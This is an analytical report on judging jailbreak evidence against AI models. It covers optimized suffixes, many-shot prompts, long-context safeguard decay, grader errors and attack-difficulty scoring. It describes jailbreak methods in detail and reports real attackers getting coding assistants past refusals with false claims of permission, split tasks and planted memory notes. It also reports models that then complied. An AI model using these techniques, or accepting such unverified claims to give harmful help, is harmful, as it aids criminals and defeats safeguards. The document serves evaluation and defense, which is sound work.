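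The choice of grader can determine whether an attack appears to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong had a 96.0% success rate when graded by a search for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% when graded by a newer model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they read, 31 only translated the request back into English.

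Better graders still make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated graders with human votes on 596 replies. A classifier built for grading caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose chat models missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful ones. In a human audit reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), leading AI graders on average did no better than chance on replies to adversarial attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the close agreement that StrongREJECT achieved in 2024, unless a grader's accuracy on one set of attacks and models is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. State A should therefore have people check its grader on replies to the actual exhibits.

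Grading errors would hurt Exhibit A the most. If the grader mistakes 3% of unhelpful replies for help, about three of Exhibit A's successes, half of its total, would be false, as would about two of Exhibit B's 41. The bare requests wouldn't expose the problem, because plain refusals are easy to grade. But State A claims only 59 successes, few enough for chemists to read every one. The chemists should not know which input produced which reply, and they should also read some of the failures, mixed in with the successes, so that the adjudicator can see how often they disagree with each other.

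A reply that does contain real help may still be worse than what the model could give without a jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with harmless questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. They define the tax as the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

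jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. The tax reached 92% in the worst case, which would cut a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 94% to about 8%. The attacks with the highest tax had another AI model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, while many-shot prompts reduced accuracy only slightly. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax, so Exhibit B's 41 successes don't by themselves show that the answers were good, but the small loss of accuracy with other many-shot prompts gives the laboratory reason for concern.

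Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy less in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on models from their employer, Anthropic. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Suffixes from the greedy coordinate gradient method caused almost no loss in any of the models.

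Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit among Llama models of different sizes. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference, since 19 of the 28 in the Anthropic study wrote the request in a cipher, which weaker models struggled to decode. An AI developer would also benefit from showing that jailbroken answers are useless, but Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax, which counts in the study's favor. However, their tests were multiple-choice, and models' performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. Jailbreaking could therefore degrade instructions for a long synthesis, where one wrong step ruins the product, more than these averages suggest.

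To measure the tax in the invented case, the adjudicator would ideally compare the exhibits' replies with those of a version of the accused model that never refuses, which only the laboratory could supply. Without that version, the adjudicator could attach each exhibit to harmless chemistry questions of similar difficulty and measure how far accuracy falls. Souly and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-4o with general-knowledge questions and found that the jailbreaks that overcame the most refusals tended to lower accuracy the most.

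### What twenty tokens can carry

Suppose that chemists confirm that one of Exhibit A's replies is a correct and detailed synthesis route. The laboratory might respond that State A hid the answer in the suffix. A simple count limits how much State A could have hidden. If the model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, each token in the suffix is one choice among 128,000, which can carry at most log₂(128,000) ≈ 16.97 bits of information. Twenty tokens can carry at most:

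20 × 16.97 ≈ 339 bits ≈ 42 bytes

The suffix can hold about 42 letters of plain text, while a 500-word route has around 3,000 characters. English is so predictable that a very good compression program needs only about one bit per character, but the route would still take up 3,000 bits, almost nine times what the suffix can hold. A long and correct technical answer must therefore draw on the model's weights.

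The limit holds however State A encodes its message. With the request fixed and the temperature at zero, each suffix leads to one reply, so the 2³³⁹ possible suffixes can lead to at most 2³³⁹ different replies. At a higher temperature, picking the best of a million replies adds at most log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. To apply the count, the adjudicator needs to know how many replies State A collected.

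The request also carries information. A 60-token request can hold about 1,000 bits, so it could name the starting materials and most of the steps, leaving the model to fill in a temperature. The chemists should compare the reply with the whole input, not just the suffix.

Even a 42-byte suffix may be long enough to contain the critical detail, such as the name of a catalyst when the rest of the synthesis route is in textbooks. The adjudicator should therefore ask which details in the reply a novice could not easily find elsewhere, and whether any of them could have come from the input.

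The count sets no useful limit for Exhibit B. If its 256 dialogues average 100 tokens each, they could carry about 54,000 bytes, enough for a long manual. Exhibit C is a single sentence, so the count works about as well for it as for Exhibit A.

The count concerns only where the content came from. It doesn't show that the model would have given the route to someone who didn't use the suffix.

### Forcing a model to print arbitrary text

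The laboratory's better objection is that optimized inputs can make a model print text there is no other reason to expect from it, so the forbidden reply may reflect the search and not the model. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 256 tokens of gibberish made Llama 2 print a particular 15-digit number every time. That output is not evidence that the model had already learned the number. In another test, 64 tokens made a customer-service chatbot grant a refund that its instructions forbade.

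These results are consistent with the information count. Fifteen digits contain about 50 bits. The 256 input tokens came from a permitted set of 25,420 and could have carried about 3,700 bits, or 75 times as much, so the search used the input very inefficiently. Geiping and colleagues also found that longer numbers needed longer inputs, and that the required input length may grow faster than the length of the number. If forcing a recipe were as inefficient as forcing digits, 20 tokens would be far too few.

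A recipe is easier to force than random digits because the model can predict much of it. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make the model continue with a chosen token. They succeeded 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage. When they chose targets evenly from the model's whole ranking of possible next tokens, from most to least likely, they succeeded 46% of the time on one model. Both figures are minimums because a better search might have succeeded more often, and both concern a single token, not a whole reply.

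Longer texts show a similar difference. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) finds that inputs of the same length can produce longer stretches of book text than of random strings. The 339-bit limit does not apply to those inputs because they were soft prompts, which are lists of freely adjustable numbers that no user could type. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) uses random text because a model can't predict it, so any that the model reproduces must have come from the input. The adjudicator might want to use random text for the same reason.

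A jailbreak search usually has to force much less than a full reply. The method described by Zou and colleagues targets only a short agreeing opening, and the model writes the rest. The record should therefore include the target text. If State A searched only for the opening, the suffix was not fitted to the chemistry that follows, so a correct route must have come from the model or the request. If State A already had a recipe and searched for an input that would reproduce it, the laboratory's objection is much stronger.

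State A also shouldn't treat the ease of the search as a sign that the model is dangerous. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used gibberish to force models to produce chosen texts, and found harmful texts no harder to force than harmless ones. The difficulty depended on how long the text was and how predictable it was to the model.

### Whether gibberish carries meaning

An optimized suffix that looks like noise may still contain instructions. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) finds that strings people cannot understand can convey information to several models, which seem to filter out the noise and infer a meaning from the remaining words. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) finds that optimized prompts consist mostly of punctuation and rare nouns, and that models' processing of them is clearly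 distinguishable from their processing of ordinary text. Both findings can be true, because a model may pick up the meaning of scattered words while still processing the string differently from a sentence.

The suffix that produced the refund reply in Geiping and colleagues' test contained misspelled fragments of that reply, including parts of the words for a complete refund and for bank details. A suffix on a weapons request might likewise contain part of a chemical's name. The adjudicator can look for such fragments, replace them with neutral tokens and run the test again. If the model still gives the correct route, the fragments did not supply it.

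### A control test with harmless nonsense

The laboratory's objection can be tested. If State A's method could have forced any text, it should also be able to force harmless nonsense. The adjudicator can have someone repeat the search with the same suffix length, computing time and number of attempts, but with a nonsense text as the target. For Exhibit A, this control search should run on the same open-weight model as the original.

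Random tokens are a poor choice of nonsense target, because a search for a 20-token suffix that produces 40 of them will almost certainly fail, whatever the model was trained on. There are 128,000⁴⁰ possible strings of 40 tokens but only 128,000²⁰ possible suffixes. Each suffix produces one output at temperature zero, so the suffixes can force at most one in 128,000²⁰ of those strings. The adjudicator would learn nothing from the failure beyond what this count already shows.

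A fairer control is a fake recipe for an invented compound, matched to the real one in length, style, and how predictable it is to the model. The adjudicator can check predictability from the probabilities the model assigns to the recipe's tokens. If the search forces the fake recipe as easily as the real one, State A has not shown that the model knew which was real. If the search repeatedly produces the real recipe but fails on fake ones, the model probably contributed the knowledge. When State A searched only for an opening in which the model agrees to help, the control should be a nonsense opening of the same length. Forcing the nonsense opening would show that the search can force openings in general, but it would not change where the later chemistry came from.

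Under a red line on safeguards, even a recipe that the input forced the model to produce could show that a filter on the model's outputs failed to stop it. State A would need better evidence to show a breach of a red line on capability.

### The adversarial compression ratio

Researchers face a similar problem when they try to prove that a model has memorized a text, which is also a question in copyright lawsuits. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed comparing the length of the text with the length of the shortest input that produces it. For a model *M* and a text *y*, the adversarial compression ratio is:

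ACR(*M*, *y*) = |*y*| / |*x*\*|

Here *x*\* is the shortest input that makes the model print exactly the text *y* at temperature zero, and the bars mean length in tokens. Under this definition, the text counts as memorized if it was in the training data and the ratio is above 1. The reasoning is that an input shorter than the text could not simply have supplied it. Nobody can check every possible input, so in practice a search finds a short one that may not be the shortest, and the true ratio may be higher.

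In one example, Llama 2 received a request for a famous quote followed by two optimized tokens, and replied with a 16-word quotation about imperfection and madness. If the quotation is 26 tokens long, the ratio of output tokens to optimized input tokens is 26 / 2 = 13. Including the request's roughly seven tokens in the input lowers the ratio to about 3. An adjudicator who wants to know what the model contributed should use the lower figure, because the request told the model what kind of text to produce.

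Schwarzschild and colleagues then instructed the model not to give famous quotes. It refused the plain request, but an optimized suffix of nearly the same length as before still made it produce the quotation. The instruction had changed how the model responded without removing what it had learned.

As a check, they tried 100 random strings and news sentences published after the models' training, and never found an input shorter than the text. But Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, used the same procedure on Llama 2 and found a shorter input for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training. The model can't have memorized that remark, so an input shorter than the text (a ratio above 1) does not prove memorization.

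The ratio has another weakness as evidence about weapons, because it doesn't measure whether a reply is true. If a 50-token input leads to a 600-token reply at temperature zero, the ratio for that reply is at least 12, whatever the reply says. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge a related exception, in which a short instruction to count to 1,000 produces a very high ratio. A high ratio suggests that the model composed the text, but a chemist still has to judge whether the recipe works.

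Cooper and colleagues recommend replacing the fixed threshold with a matched comparison. The tester applies the same procedure to the text in question and to *N* control texts that the model cannot have memorized, and gives each a score for how readily the model produces it. Then the tester calculates:

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

A small result means the text stands out from the controls. The method is meant for memorized text, but the adjudicator could adapt it by using fake recipes as the controls. If there are 19 fakes and all score lower than the real recipe, the result is 1/20, or 5%. With only five fakes, the result cannot fall below 1/6, or about 17%, however much higher the real recipe scores.

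If the real recipe does not stand out, the model may still know it, but State A has not proved that with this method. The calculation also assumes that, apart from being false, the fakes resemble the real recipe in every way that affects the score. The two sides are likely to disagree about whether they do, so they should agree on the fakes before anyone runs the search.

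## Long prompts filled with staged examples

Unlike a 20-token suffix, Exhibit B's 256 staged dialogues are long enough to contain dozens of recipes, so the adjudicator has to read them before attributing any of the output to the model. Long prompts are also much more common in ordinary use than strings of optimized gibberish, so a failure on a long prompt may be better evidence of how a model normally behaves.

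### How the examples work

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations, which leads the model to translate the next English word. A many-shot prompt exploits this ability with a series of staged dialogues, each serving as one example, or "shot", followed by the attacker's real request.

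Researchers had already tried prompts with a handful of staged dialogues. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used hundreds, which became possible when developers extended the amount of text a model can read at once. They had a model without harmlessness training write the dialogues, shuffled them, and sent them with the real request as a single message. Claude 2.0 resisted requests about matters such as weapons and disinformation after 5 examples, but complied consistently after 256. Compliance was still rising at the longest prompts, which were about 70,000 tokens. On a separate test of yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B give the harmful answers.

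The attack's success followed a power law. If *p*(*n*) is the probability of a particular harmful reply after *n* examples, then, averaged over many requests:

−log *p*(*n*) = *C n*^(−α) + *K*

The left side is the same kind of loss that a suffix search tries to reduce. *C* sets how high the loss starts, α sets how quickly examples reduce it, and *K* is a floor that more examples cannot get below. The following invented figures, with *K* at zero, show why a defender should care most about α:

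| Examples | *C* = 10, α = 0.5 | *C* = 20, α = 0.5 | *C* = 10, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 0.7% |

Doubling *C* makes the model look far safer when a tester uses one example, but an attacker can cancel the improvement by using four times as many. Lowering α keeps the probability low even after 1,024 examples.

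Anil and colleagues tried ordinary safety training and training on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, but both mainly increased the number of examples an attack needed to work. They also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, and that in-context learning on harmless tasks follows power laws too. If the attacks and harmless in-context learning depend on the same mechanism, removing the weakness could damage an ability that users value.

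Changing the prompt worked better. Against an attack with 205 examples, placing warnings before and after the user's text cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, though adding demonstrations of refusals at the beginning cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues left open how much the warnings would reduce the model's usefulness.

### Later defenses and newer models

Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the slope, on the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. They stripped user input of the markers that separate user turns from assistant turns, so that the staged dialogue looked less like a real one. They also trained the model to refuse at the end of many-shot prompts, including prompts with made-up markers. On one set of harmful questions preceded by 48 examples, the training alone raised the share of acceptable replies from about 55% to 98%.

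The result may not carry over to Exhibit B. The model could read only 8,192 tokens, less than a sixth of what Exhibit B contains. Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolated that the trained model would start failing on that set of questions at about 256 examples, which is also the number State A used.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning. A model represents each request as a long list of numbers, and harmful requests normally fall in a region associated with refusal. In two small models, adding examples moved a harmful request steadily out of that region, and after 16 examples it lay among the harmless requests. The mathematical argument is an approximation that assumes each example has a small effect, so it explains the drift but does not prove that adding examples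 is equivalent to real fine-tuning.

Their defense adds one harmful request and a refusal after the user's message. On a standard set of harmful requests, it reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 4.2%. Putting the same refusal at the start of the prompt reduced the rate only to 58.0%, which may help explain why Anil and colleagues' opening demonstrations had so little effect.

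Without any added defense, Chen and colleagues' many-shot prompts succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, the rate was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Exhibit B's 41% is much higher, although the requests and grading differ. A model that resisted staged examples could still be vulnerable to other long attacks. On one set of requests, many-shot prompts succeeded against GPT-4o 10.1% of the time, while a conversation that escalated gradually succeeded every time.

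More recent models vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues) tested 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques, which included inventing earlier turns in which the assistant had complied. It counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons. It found 448 universal combinations for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals don't isolate the effect of the invented turns, and the tests weren't designed to measure prompts with hundreds of them. Still, if the red line concerns safeguards, the results make it harder for the laboratory to argue that every developer's model is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

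### Subtracting what the prompt supplied

A many-shot prompt requires only black-box access and a supply of harmful dialogues. In 2024 the standard version required a developer API, because apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented conversation history. The prompt is also readable, so an adjudicator can understand it more easily than a string of gibberish.

Reading it is necessary because of its size. Suppose State A's record shows that the 256 examples average 200 tokens each. With the same vocabulary of 128,000 tokens as before, the most they could carry is:

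256 × 200 = 51,200 tokens

51,200 × 16.97 ≈ 869,000 bits ≈ 109 kilobytes

The suffix could carry at most 42 bytes, or 336 bits. Readable English carries far less information than the maximum possible for its length, but at four characters per token and one bit per character, the examples would still hold about 205,000 bits. A 500-word synthesis route takes up about 3,000 bits, so the examples could contain nearly 70 routes.

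The adjudicator should therefore disregard everything in the reply that was already in the prompt and judge what remains. Chemists would list every detail in the reply that matters to someone making the weapon, such as reagents, quantities, temperatures and the order of steps. They would cross out each detail that appears in the examples or the request, even in different words or another language. Then they would ask whether the rest would substantially help a novice who already has the prompt.

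The chemists should judge how important the details missing from the examples are, rather than count them. For example, a reply might contain twelve important details, nine of which are in the examples. If the other three are in any textbook, the model has contributed very little. But if one of them solves a purification problem that would have stopped a novice, the model may have given substantial help.

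Subtracting the prompt's details from the reply can underestimate the model's contribution. The examples might include five routes, only one of which works, or scatter the steps of one route across 40 dialogues. Every detail in the reply would then come from the prompt, but a novice might not have been able to choose the right route or assemble the steps. The chemists should count a correct choice or order as part of the remainder, unless the prompt also reveals it.

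The adjudicator can check the result with a second run, replacing every chemistry example with a harmful dialogue of the same length on another subject and submitting the same request. Anil and colleagues' results suggest that the altered prompt can still work. When they asked for help with deception, examples from all the other harmful categories were as effective as examples about deception. Examples about discrimination alone failed, so the replacements need to cover a range of subjects.

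If the model still gives a correct route, the examples did not supply it. If the model refuses, the result is ambiguous, because the chemistry examples may have provided the knowledge or merely made the pattern more convincing. State A could avoid this ambiguity by building its prompt without any chemistry. Anil and colleagues point out that an attacker who lacks information about biological weapons would have to leave the subject out of the examples anyway, because they could not write accurate ones.

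The test might find substantial help in 35 of the 41 successes, or in none. Only the replies that pass are evidence that the model has a forbidden capability, though the others may still show that a safeguard failed.

### When harmless text weakens refusals

If a prompt's length alone weakens refusals, a user who uploads a long report could weaken them without trying. The criminal content of the staged examples would then be irrelevant, even though the laboratory will surely be right to say that nobody accidentally types 256 conversations in which an assistant helps people commit crimes.

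In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested many-shot attacks on Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, one example repeated hundreds of times, ordinary prose, or meaningless placeholder text. These replacements often worked as well as the harmful examples, and on the Llama models harmless examples generally worked better. The success rate peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens of examples, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

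But most of these prompts also opened with a jailbreak-style instruction. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models largely resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. Much of the study therefore shows that filler helps an existing jailbreak, not that it makes a model answer a plain harmful request.

Length also cannot explain all of Anil and colleagues' results, since examples about discrimination failed where varied ones succeeded. Training may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues found that harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones against a Llama model before instruction training, and less effective afterward. Developers may have trained their models to resist the known attack without fixing a more general weakness with long inputs.

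Studies of newer models support a limited version of the length explanation. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed harmful requests word for word inside other text and asked 15 models a neutral question about the whole. The models responded safely every time without the surrounding text, and 95% of the time on average with 64,000 tokens of it. Several, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

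The models did much worse when Fu and colleagues split each request into fragments that looked incomplete on their own. At 64,000 tokens, the average share of safe responses was between 40% and 45%, depending on how the fragments fitted together. But it was only 52% to 60% even without filler, so splitting the request reduced safe responses more than length did. Someone has to design prompts like these, but an AI agent that combines information from many documents could encounter a harmful purpose spread across them without anyone having arranged it.

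A model that refuses less often does not always help more often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random text. As the text grew, GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, and Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 40% or less. But by 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast could not complete even the harmless tasks, so the drop in refusals did not produce a working harmful agent.

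Some safeguards may be more sensitive to prompt length than the model itself. A developer can place safety instructions at the start of every conversation, but *Constitutional adapters* (2026) finds that they protected less well against a jailbreak as the researchers inserted more text from old books between the instructions and the jailbreak. Eventually the model did worse with the instructions than without them. Defenses that changed the model's internal calculations at every token kept working. The laboratory's tests of its safety instructions on short prompts are therefore poor evidence of how well those instructions work in long ones.

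### Safeguards in long conversations

People also have long conversations with chatbots for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

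This is stronger evidence about ordinary behavior than any many-shot experiment, because a person in distress is not searching for a jailbreak. OpenAI also admitted it against its own interest. But the company gave no failure rate, and its example concerns emotional support. A model that becomes too agreeable toward a distressed user may still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent.

OpenAI has since reported that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder, the company also put reliability at over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described further updates meant to help ChatGPT notice subtle signs of risk that emerge over time, so the company evidently did not consider the problem solved.

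Jailbreaks can also happen early in a conversation. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker held five conversations with each of three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the fifteen conversations ended in a jailbreak, all within the first two rounds. The sample is tiny, but it is a reason not to assume that length caused a jailbreak just because the conversation could have run longer.

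Very long autonomous work creates conditions that short tests don't reproduce. OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, and observed unwanted behavior that its existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access and built new tests based on that behavior. Nobody had attacked the model, so failures of this kind are directly relevant to a red line about tendencies.

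### Which failures reflect ordinary behavior

A breach of a tendency line depends on whether the model would also have failed without the parts of the prompt that only an attacker would add.

| What came before the forbidden reply | What it shows about ordinary behavior |
|---|---|
| A real long conversation or document, then a plain request | Direct evidence, if the failure recurs |
| Repeated or meaningless filler, then a plain request | Evidence of a weakness with length, which needs confirming with realistic text |
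| Harmless filler and a jailbreak instruction | Little, because the instruction may be essential |
| A harmful request split into fragments | Little for chatbots, but more for agents that combine documents |
| Hundreds of staged harmful dialogues | Almost nothing unless harmless text has a similar effect |

Exhibit B belongs in the last row, so the adjudicator should rerun the 100 requests after 51,200 tokens of ordinary conversation, with no jailbreak instruction. If none succeeds, the 41 successes depended on the staged dialogues and are evidence about the model's resistance to attack. If 30 succeed, the laboratory can no longer attribute most of the result to State A's dialogues, because anyone who asked the same question late in a long session might get an answer.

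The cause may still lie outside the model. A separate filter might miss a request because harmless text dilutes it or because the input is too long. *LongGuard* (2026) distinguishes these explanations for safety filters with two tests. One hides an unsafe passage in harmless text, and the other fills the same length with copies of the passage. If the laboratory's filter catches the copies but misses the single request, dilution is the more likely cause, and the laboratory could try running the filter on shorter pieces of long inputs.

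## Judging who could and would mount the attack

A jailbreak that someone with no special skills could carry out counts more heavily against the laboratory than one that would take an intelligence agency a year. This difference matters most under a red line on safeguards. It matters less under a red line on capabilities, because even a very difficult attack can prove what a model can do. The adjudicator has to ask who could have produced each input and, separately, who would have reason to. Many criminals could learn to run a suffix search, but they have no reason to if lying about having permission works just as well.

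### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

Security evaluators already have a way to measure how hard an attack is. The international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the Common Criteria, comes with a methodology whose current edition is Common Criteria (2022). It adds up points for five things that an attacker needs:

| Factor | Lowest level | Levels in between | Highest level |
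|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a week: 1; two weeks: 2; a month: 4; three months: 10 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Inside knowledge | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical, known to a few individuals: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited or unnecessary: 0 | Easy, under a day: 1; moderate, under a month: 4 | Difficult, a month or more: 10 |
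| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | Several bespoke items: 9 |

The total is the attack potential. Evaluators rate 0 to 9 points as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. In an example from the methodology, a layman guesses somebody's four-digit pass number at an unguarded terminal, which takes about 42 hours on average and earns 1 point.

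A developer seeking certification chooses the level of attacker that its product should withstand. If an attack at or below that level works, the product fails. If a harder attack works, evaluators record it as a "residual vulnerability", which does not stop the product from passing. A successful attack worth 9 points or fewer makes a product fail at every level.

A developer cannot excuse a failure by saying that the input was strange. The methodology allows any method of attack, and evaluators following it should try malformed and unexpected input.

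### Scores for the three exhibits

The evaluator has to judge which level fits each factor, so State A and the laboratory could dispute any of the scores below. State A did not submit the input in the last column, a suffix found by running the search on the accused model's own secret weights.

| Factor | Exhibit C (claim of permission) | Exhibit B (many-shot prompt) | Exhibit A (suffix), searching for it | Exhibit A, copying it | Suffix from secret weights |
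|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Expertise | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Inside knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **1** | **5** | **9** | **1** | **43** |
| Rating | Basic | Basic | Basic | Basic | Beyond High |

Exhibit C requires only an account. It gets 1 point for access because access is easy but carries some risk, since the laboratory can log what users type and ban them. Exhibit B requires somebody who understands many-shot prompts and can get an unrestricted open-weight model to write 256 dialogues, which might take a few days.

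For Exhibit A, both the search method and the weights of the related model are public, so the attacker needs no inside knowledge. A proficient person could run the published method. The processors for the search count as specialised equipment, which the methodology defines as equipment the attacker does not have at hand but can acquire without undue effort. The total is 9 points if the search took six days, but if it took ten, the total would be 10 and the rating Enhanced-Basic. The computing time in State A's evidence record could therefore change the result.

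Copying the finished suffix is as easy as typing the false claim of permission. The general methodology gives one score for finding and using an attack together, but smartcard evaluators score the two separately, according to slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices. The adjudicator should also score them separately for jailbreaks, because one skilled person can post a suffix that thousands of unskilled people then paste.

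The copying score applies only while the suffix still works. GlobalPlatform's slides note that smartcards are often hard to update, whereas connected devices often receive regular patches. A hosted model is more like a connected device. Google's *AI risk and resilience* describes hackers who tried and failed to get ransomware code with publicly available jailbreak prompts.

An attacker who wanted the suffix from secret weights would first have to steal the weights, which would take experts in network intrusion and machine learning, months of work, and long access to systems the laboratory guards closely. These scores are guesses, but the rating does not depend much on them. If the theft took only a month, needed only moderate access, and involved weights that counted as sensitive instead of critical, the total would still be 4 + 8 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 27, which is Beyond High.

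The two suffixes might look equally meaningless, and an adjudicator who saw only the strings could not tell which attack scored 9 points for the effort required and which scored 43. The difference comes mostly from the laboratory's decision to publish the weights of a related model.

An attacker without the weights may also have an easier option than stealing them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an adversary who makes random changes to an input, keeps the best one and repeats, without ever computing a gradient. Somebody could try this on a hosted model if its replies gave enough feedback to tell better strings from worse ones. That might take a month, a proficient person and moderate access, for 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 points. The laboratory might notice the flood of odd queries. When attackers can substitute one resource for another, the methodology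 requires evaluators to consider the lower-scoring combination, so the score of 43 would apply only if no easier route led to the same kind of output.

### What the score leaves out

According to the methodology, its point values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies. They were not designed for language models and do not account for success rate, which matters a great deal for jailbreaks. A certified product fails if a single attack at the chosen level works. That makes sense for a lock, but a language model may comply with almost any request once in a thousand attempts. The adjudicator should therefore set a minimum success rate to go with the score.

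The methodology discusses motivation at length but gives it no points. It explains that, except at the extremes, it is hard to infer the probability of an attack from the attacker's motivation. To judge who would mount the attack, the adjudicator needs evidence of what attackers have done.

### What attackers type

Some of the best evidence comes from prompt logs that the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini (Biasini, 2026, *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*). Most of the time the attacker just wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied. The logs contained no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks, and the pattern held across models and companies.

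Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, gives more detail on the same research. Attackers often claimed to own the systems they were attacking or to be taking part in a hacking competition. Some split a project into pieces that each looked harmless. One fraud operator saved a note in a tool's memory that all targets were pre-approved, and so didn't have to repeat the lie in each session. Another model described a bulk-mail operation as close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the operator claimed, without proof, that the recipients were the operator's own users.

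These findings weaken the laboratory's position on Exhibit C. Real attackers use false claims of permission, often successfully, so the laboratory cannot dismiss the tactic as something only a hostile state's testers would think of.

The logs are weaker evidence about Exhibits A and B. Talos could read them only because, in Biasini's words, "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts". Careful attackers leave fewer logs to find, and they are also the most likely to use advanced methods. Nobody knows what share of all attackers the collection represents. Even if none of 300 randomly chosen attackers used an optimized suffix, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share would run up to about 1.3%. A share that size would hardly matter for spam, but it might for nerve agents.

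The logs also concern hacking. Coding tools have to help security testers who do have permission, so developers may have trained them to accept claims of permission more readily than a model should when somebody asks about nerve agents. One of the three kinds of activity Talos found was vulnerability research, including work for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. Some of the people who claimed permission for this research may have been telling the truth.

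Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports much the same methods in a different sample, the misuse of Google's own Gemini models. Some attackers posed as students or researchers. In one case, Gemini refused to identify weaknesses in a system that an attacker had already compromised. The attacker then claimed to be in a hacking competition, got useful help, and kept using the same story for several weeks.

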